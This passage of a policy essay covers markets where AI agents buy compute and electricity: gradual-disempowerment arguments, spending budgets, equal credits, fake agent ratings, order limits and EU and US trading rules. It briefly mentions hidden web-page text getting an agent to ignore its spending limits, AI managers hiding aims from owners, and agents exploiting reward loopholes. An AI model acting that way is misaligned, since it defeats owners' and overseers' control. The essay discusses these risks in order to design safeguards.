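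Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would keep serving citizens whose work and taxes they no longer needed. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, compares such states with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live off oil, and claims that most of their citizens are in abject poverty. The poverty claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend much of their oil income on citizens but give them little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. The effect of such income seems to depend heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

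Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the ways people organise and fight back when they see a threat. This is a good reason to doubt that any decline would be smooth or inevitable, but resistance can come too late. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut down the companies without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

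### Where the disagreement lies

The arguments from ownership, human demand and government all assume that AI systems do what people want. If AI managers follow their owners' instructions and give honest advice, owners can collect profits and stop pointless investment, and officials can find out what to tax. If the managers have other aims and can hide them, owners and officials may lose control even though they keep their formal powers.

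Davidson largely accepts this. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve AI systems with the wrong aims or leave a few people in control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition could displace people even if every AI system followed its developers' intentions. Suppose every company's board meets its AI manager once a week to check its plans, but the meetings delay decisions. A board that cancels them wins business from its rivals, so the others cancel theirs too, although they would all prefer to keep the meetings. The boards end up with less control even though every AI manager has obeyed its board.

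Davidson replies that only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and that they could agree to avoid such an outcome with the help of truthful AI advisers. That is plausible if there are only a handful of companies, but less so in his most favourable scenario for the opposing view, which has about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of companies adapting their models.

Even if AI systems obeyed their owners and competitors cooperated, the hospital could still end up with 4 MW, because the people who own the systems might want the power for something else.

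## Rules and limits that tie the trade to human decisions

Suppose a storm is approaching and the flood-forecasting firm's AI agent needs 200 GPU-hours before midnight. The agent will choose the seller and agree on the price, so this is a trade at the second degree of autonomy. People can still set terms for the trade by controlling the agent's money, the rules of the market and the consequences of the trade.

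### Budgets and approvals

At $3 per GPU-hour, the agent needs $600. If the firm puts exactly that amount in the agent's wallet, the firm can't lose more on this purchase. The wallet or a bank has to enforce the limit, because hidden text on a web page might get the agent to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

A budget caps the loss, but the agent could still spend all $600 on machines too slow to finish by midnight. The limit also has to cover all the owner's agents combined. If the firm has 20 agents with $600 each and they all react to the same false storm warning, it could lose $12,000.

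The firm could have an employee approve each purchase, but 200 purchases a day at three minutes each would take ten hours. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval only for higher bids, which is much more practical. Like the payment caps on agent wallets, the threshold has to cover total spending, not just single purchases. The forecast will still be late if a purchase needs approval at 11 p.m. and no one is available to give it.

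### Equal starting endowments

The firm's own limits don't stop a richer buyer from outbidding it for every GPU, as the machines outbid the hospital in the previous section. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency. Agents would bid this currency for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

The proposal builds on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered such an auction fair if it passed the "envy test", meaning that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and one agent spends them all on GPU-hours while the other buys an archive of river levels. The GPU-hours might be worth far more in dollars than the archive, but neither user envies the other, because both had the same number of credits and could have bid for either.

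Tomašev and colleagues accept that, even with equal credits, a more capable agent may bid better or get more out of the same resources. People without an agent would need another way to have their preferences counted. Equal credits also ignore need, so a flood-warning service for 50,000 people would get no more credits than a hobbyist unless the residents gave it some of theirs.

Anyone who opened five accounts would collect five endowments. The suggested defence is proof of personhood, which checks that each account belongs to a different human, for example by scanning irises or having people vouch for one another. This would stop fake accounts, but somebody could still pay 100 real people for their credits.

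### Mission economies

Tomašev and colleagues also want markets that reward agents for working towards a public goal. They call these "mission economies", after the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on how governments can direct innovation.

A government might, for instance, pay $1,000 for each flood an agent predicts. In a region with five floods a year, an agent that gave a warning every day would earn $5,000 without any skill. If the government deducted $100 for each false alarm, the same agent would lose $31,000. A profit-seeking agent would then give a warning only when it thought the chance of a flood was above about 9%, the point where the expected reward equals the expected penalty. Officials therefore influence how many false alarms residents receive when they set the two amounts.

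Tomašev and colleagues think agents may be easier to steer this way than people, whose motives are more complicated. But they acknowledge that mission-oriented policies have yet to produce results in many of the areas where governments have tried or planned them. Critics say such policies oversimplify problems, favour particular companies and can damage other goals. Faster agents would not fix these problems, and they might find loopholes in a badly written reward sooner than people would.

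### Capacity reserved for priority users

When a grid runs short of power, rules as well as price determine who gets electricity. Utilities cut off neighbourhoods in turn and try to spare the lines that serve hospitals and emergency services. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires new users of at least 75 MW, such as large data centres, to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected in an emergency.

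A rule like this could have protected the hospital, which could afford only 4.1 of the 100 MW after ten rounds of trading. Reserving 10 MW for the hospital at the original price would more than double its supply. The machines would share the other 90 MW, and their price would rise only slightly, from 2.43 to 2.59 per MW.

The list of priority users has to be right. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, Texas utilities cut power to gas wells and processing plants that nobody had listed as critical. Less gas then reached the power stations, which made the power shortage worse.

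A compute provider with 1,000 GPUs could similarly reserve 100 for emergency forecasts. If they sat idle, the provider would lose $7,200 a day in rent at $3 per GPU-hour. It could recover much of this by renting them out as spot capacity and taking them back when a storm came. Somebody would still have to decide which jobs count as emergencies, because every buyer would have a reason to call its own job urgent.

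### Checking who the seller is

The agent now finds an unknown seller offering GPU-hours at $1.50, half the usual price. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, is meant to help agents decide whether to trust such a seller. It lets anyone register an agent, describe its services and rate other people's agents. It also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but that part was not yet running in spring 2026.

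*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
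| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 7% of the 173,473 registered agents declare a service in a valid file. Many of the rest are placeholders, some of them legitimate, because platforms register identities in bulk and assign them later. Even a declared service might not work.

The ratings are even less useful. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Owners can't rate their own agents from the same address, but they can from a new wallet. The ratings also have no fixed scale, so one extreme rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

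On Base, each rating costs about $0.0027 in network fees, so the seller in this example could give itself 1,000 perfect ratings for $2.70, far less than the $300 it stands to make from the flood firm.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. Unrelated customers of one exchange could also have the same source, so the proportions flagged may be too high. Regardless of this test, fake ratings cost little and evidence of payment is missing, which is reason enough for an agent to ignore the scores.

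Among other fixes, the paper recommends using the median rating instead of the average and requiring proof of payment. The median alone would achieve little, because a seller with ten honest ratings of 50 could raise its median to 100 with 11 fake ratings, at a cost of 3 cents. Proof of payment would help more, but a seller can pay itself and get the money back, as many x402 wallets have done. The paper also recommends limiting the influence of all wallets with the same funder and making reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if a rating proves false. These two measures address self-payment better.

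*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include not only a name or wallet address but also links to its operator, its model version, the tasks and spending it is allowed, and evidence of its past behaviour. A firm harmed by the agent would then at least know which operator to sue.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest digital credentials for this purpose. A marketplace could sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 rentals, and the buyer's agent could verify the signature. Regulators could revoke the credentials of sellers who cheat, or even ban trade with unregistered agents. Credentials are only as reliable as their issuers, and an honest new seller would start with none.

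### Order limits, price caps and trading halts

If an agent mistakenly orders 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 200, an exchange that caps orders at 500 would reject the order. But the agent could still buy the same amount in 40 orders of 500, so the exchange also needs to limit each buyer's daily total.

In November 2023, a mistaken sell order pushed Finland's day-ahead electricity price to about −€500 per MWh for much of the following day. Willis and Parker cite the incident in *Are you ready for REMIT II?* as a reason for order limits, though they note that such errors have apparently been human so far.

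A price cap protects buyers from sudden price rises. If the storm makes every forecaster want GPUs at once, the price might jump from $3 to $12 an hour, and the agent's $600 would buy only 50 hours. With a cap of $5, it could buy 120 hours if enough GPUs were available. But buyers would want more GPUs at that price than there are, so the market would have to ration them by order of arrival, by lottery or by priority. Order of arrival favours whoever has the fastest program. The cap also gives owners less reason to bring spare machines online.

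Exchanges can stop trading when prices move too fast. US stock exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, which gives people time to find out what is happening. But traders may rush to sell before a halt. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, and the regulator suspended it after stock markets closed early on two of the first four trading days.

Trading halts are harder to use for electricity, because customers keep using power while the exchange is closed and the grid operator still has to balance supply and demand. In a compute market, jobs already running could continue during a halt, but the flood firm would lose some of the time it has left before midnight.

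Tomašev and colleagues propose stopping individual agents or transactions instead. Software would monitor every trade, a second automated system would place temporary holds and gather evidence, and human experts would see only the most serious or unusual cases. If the market handled a million trades a day and the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 1,000 honest trades would be held up daily. The flood firm's purchase could easily be one of them, since a sudden large order late in the evening looks unusual.

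### Separate money for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a special currency could also keep a crash among agents from spreading to everyone else. Suppose each owner could exchange only $100 worth of agent credits a day for ordinary money. If the credits collapsed in value, the losses would reach bank accounts slowly and people would have time to respond.

This barrier is weak for compute and electricity, since agents and households would still share a grid. People would also sell valuable credits privately for dollars, as players of online games do with virtual gold. Google's internal chip market can use credits more safely because everyone who receives them works for the company.

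### After the purchase

If an agent chooses cheap GPUs that turn out not to exist, its firm will want to know why. A useful record would include the agent's instructions, the model version, the offers the agent saw, the limits in force and who set them. European financial trading rules already require firms to record who made and who approved each material change to a trading algorithm.

A log records what an agent did, but it may not show why. ACM's full market study notes that algorithms can document trading decisions, but complex algorithms, especially those based on machine learning, may be hard to explain. An investigator could rerun the model with the same inputs to see whether it makes the same choice. A firm that rents its model can't rerun it once the developer has withdrawn that version.

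Deciding who should pay is harder when several agents contributed to the loss. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm, including a faulty model, a malicious request and behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. They suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. A victim then wouldn't have to prove which agent was at fault. But such a group has no assets of its own, so the law would also have to determine each owner's share of the damages.

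To collect tax, governments need to know who is trading. In the EU, the sales tax on a digital service sold to a consumer depends on where the consumer lives, which a wallet address doesn't reveal. Governments could also use tax to discourage very rapid trading. With a 0.1% tax on each purchase, the flood firm would pay 60 cents on its $600 purchase, while a program that bought and resold the same GPU-hours 1,000 times a day would pay about $600 a day.

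### What EU law requires of electricity traders

The data centre that sells the GPU-hours also has to buy electricity. If it uses an algorithm to buy on a European power exchange, much stricter rules apply to that trade. In 2024 the European Union added Article 5a to REMIT, its law against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. A firm that trades by algorithm must now:

- notify its national regulator and ACER
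- test and monitor its trading systems, and have a plan for when they fail
- set limits that prevent mistaken orders and disorderly trading
- keep records for five years that let the regulator check all this.

The regulator can also ask for a description of the firm's strategy, limits and tests. The law covers any program that sets the price, quantity or timing of an order with little or no human intervention, so it applies to a simple script as well as an AI agent. According to ACER, firms must also declare algorithms they buy from a supplier.

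By early 2026, 671 firms had declared algorithmic trading. They made up 3% of the 21,169 registered firms and 24% of the 2,812 active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter. Neither percentage measures compliance, because nobody knows how many firms use algorithms. From 29 October 2027, trade reports must identify the algorithm used, so ACER can look for firms that report an algorithm but never declared it, although a firm could omit it from its trade reports and also fail to declare it.

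A firm can declare an algorithm and still control it poorly. When ACM checked Dutch market participants, all the firms said they had controls that act before an order goes out. But their procedures for developing, testing, approving and monitoring algorithms were limited, and some firms looked for irregular trading only manually and occasionally. ACM adds that traders should not be able to raise a limit on their own, which is a sensible rule for AI agents too.

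Testing each firm's program separately can also miss problems that arise when programs interact. ACM gives the example of a "robot battle", in which two algorithms keep reacting to each other and may send misleading signals about supply and demand.

Another gap arises when a firm lets somebody else trade through its account, as happened without permission in the Spanish case. Article 5a requires firms that offer such access to report it, but ACER has found that some firms fill in this part of the register incorrectly.

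Regulators also have far more data than they can investigate. ACER collects over 80 million transaction records a day, and in the year to March 2026 it alerted national regulators to 25 instances of suspicious behaviour. Firms that arrange trades, such as exchanges and brokers, submitted 204 reports of suspicious trading in 2025, twice as many as the year before. ACER still wants these firms to rely less on basic monitoring tools.

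### Rules for trading compute

GPU rental appears to have no equivalent of Article 5a. The flood firm doesn't have to tell a regulator about its agent, test the agent or limit its orders. The table compares GPU rental with electricity and with the compute futures that CME and others want to list in the United States.

| | Wholesale electricity in the EU | GPU rental | US compute futures, if approved |
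|---|---|---|---|
| Must traders tell the regulator about their algorithms? | Yes | Apparently not | No, under present rules |
| Who sets order limits? | The trader, by law | The buyer, seller or marketplace, if anyone | Exchanges and brokers |
| Is manipulation illegal? | Yes | Probably, in the US | Yes |

US commodity law bans manipulation in the underlying market as well as in futures, and its definition of a commodity includes services on which people trade futures. Approving compute futures would therefore strengthen the case that the ban covers GPU rentals, but it would not require anyone to declare algorithms. In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring some algorithmic traders to register, but it withdrew the plan in 2020 and chose to regulate mainly through the exchanges.

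The CFTC is still deciding how to treat compute. In August 2026 it asked for comments on compute derivatives, which *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (Reuters, 2026) describes as an early step. It had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

Companies that want markets in compute derivatives mostly favour regulating them under existing law. Ornn, a compute infrastructure company, thinks current commodity law, including its protections against manipulation, can cover them (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). The Hyperliquid Policy Center wants case-by-case approval and standards for price benchmarks, market surveillance and risk controls (Srinivasan, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute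 futures and perpetuals*). Both proposals concern derivatives, so even if the CFTC accepted them in full, an agent renting GPUs to run a forecast would face few new rules.

Compute futures on an EU exchange would probably come under the EU's financial-market rules, which already regulate algorithmic trading. These rules would not cover ordinary GPU rentals. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, has issued a briefing to help national authorities supervise algorithmic trading more consistently, including when firms outsource their trading systems.

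### What the limits cost

Waiting ten minutes for a person's approval hardly matters for a month-long training run, but it could make a flood warning useless. The firm could approve a larger emergency budget before the storm season, so that a person still makes the decision but doesn't have to be awake when the agent spends the money.

Compliance also costs small traders more per MWh. Suppose testing, monitoring and record-keeping cost €50,000 a year. A firm that trades a million MWh a year pays 5 cents per MWh, while one that trades 10,000 MWh pays €5. Article 5a reduces the difference by requiring controls "suitable to the business", but even a simple system needs someone to run it. Exempting small traders would help, provided that all accounts under one owner count as one trader, so that a large firm can't qualify by splitting itself into small ones.

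Strict rules can also drive trade elsewhere. Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, and by 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax the following year. Trade in compute could move even more easily, because a GPU in another country can run the same forecast and return the result in seconds. Electricity trade is harder to move, because a European factory has to get its power from the grid it is connected to.

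Rules for data centres would be harder to avoid than rules for the agents that rent from them. An owner can move an agent to another server in minutes, but a large data centre takes years to build. It also needs a grid connection, which a regulator can make conditional on the operator keeping records, identifying customers or reserving capacity.
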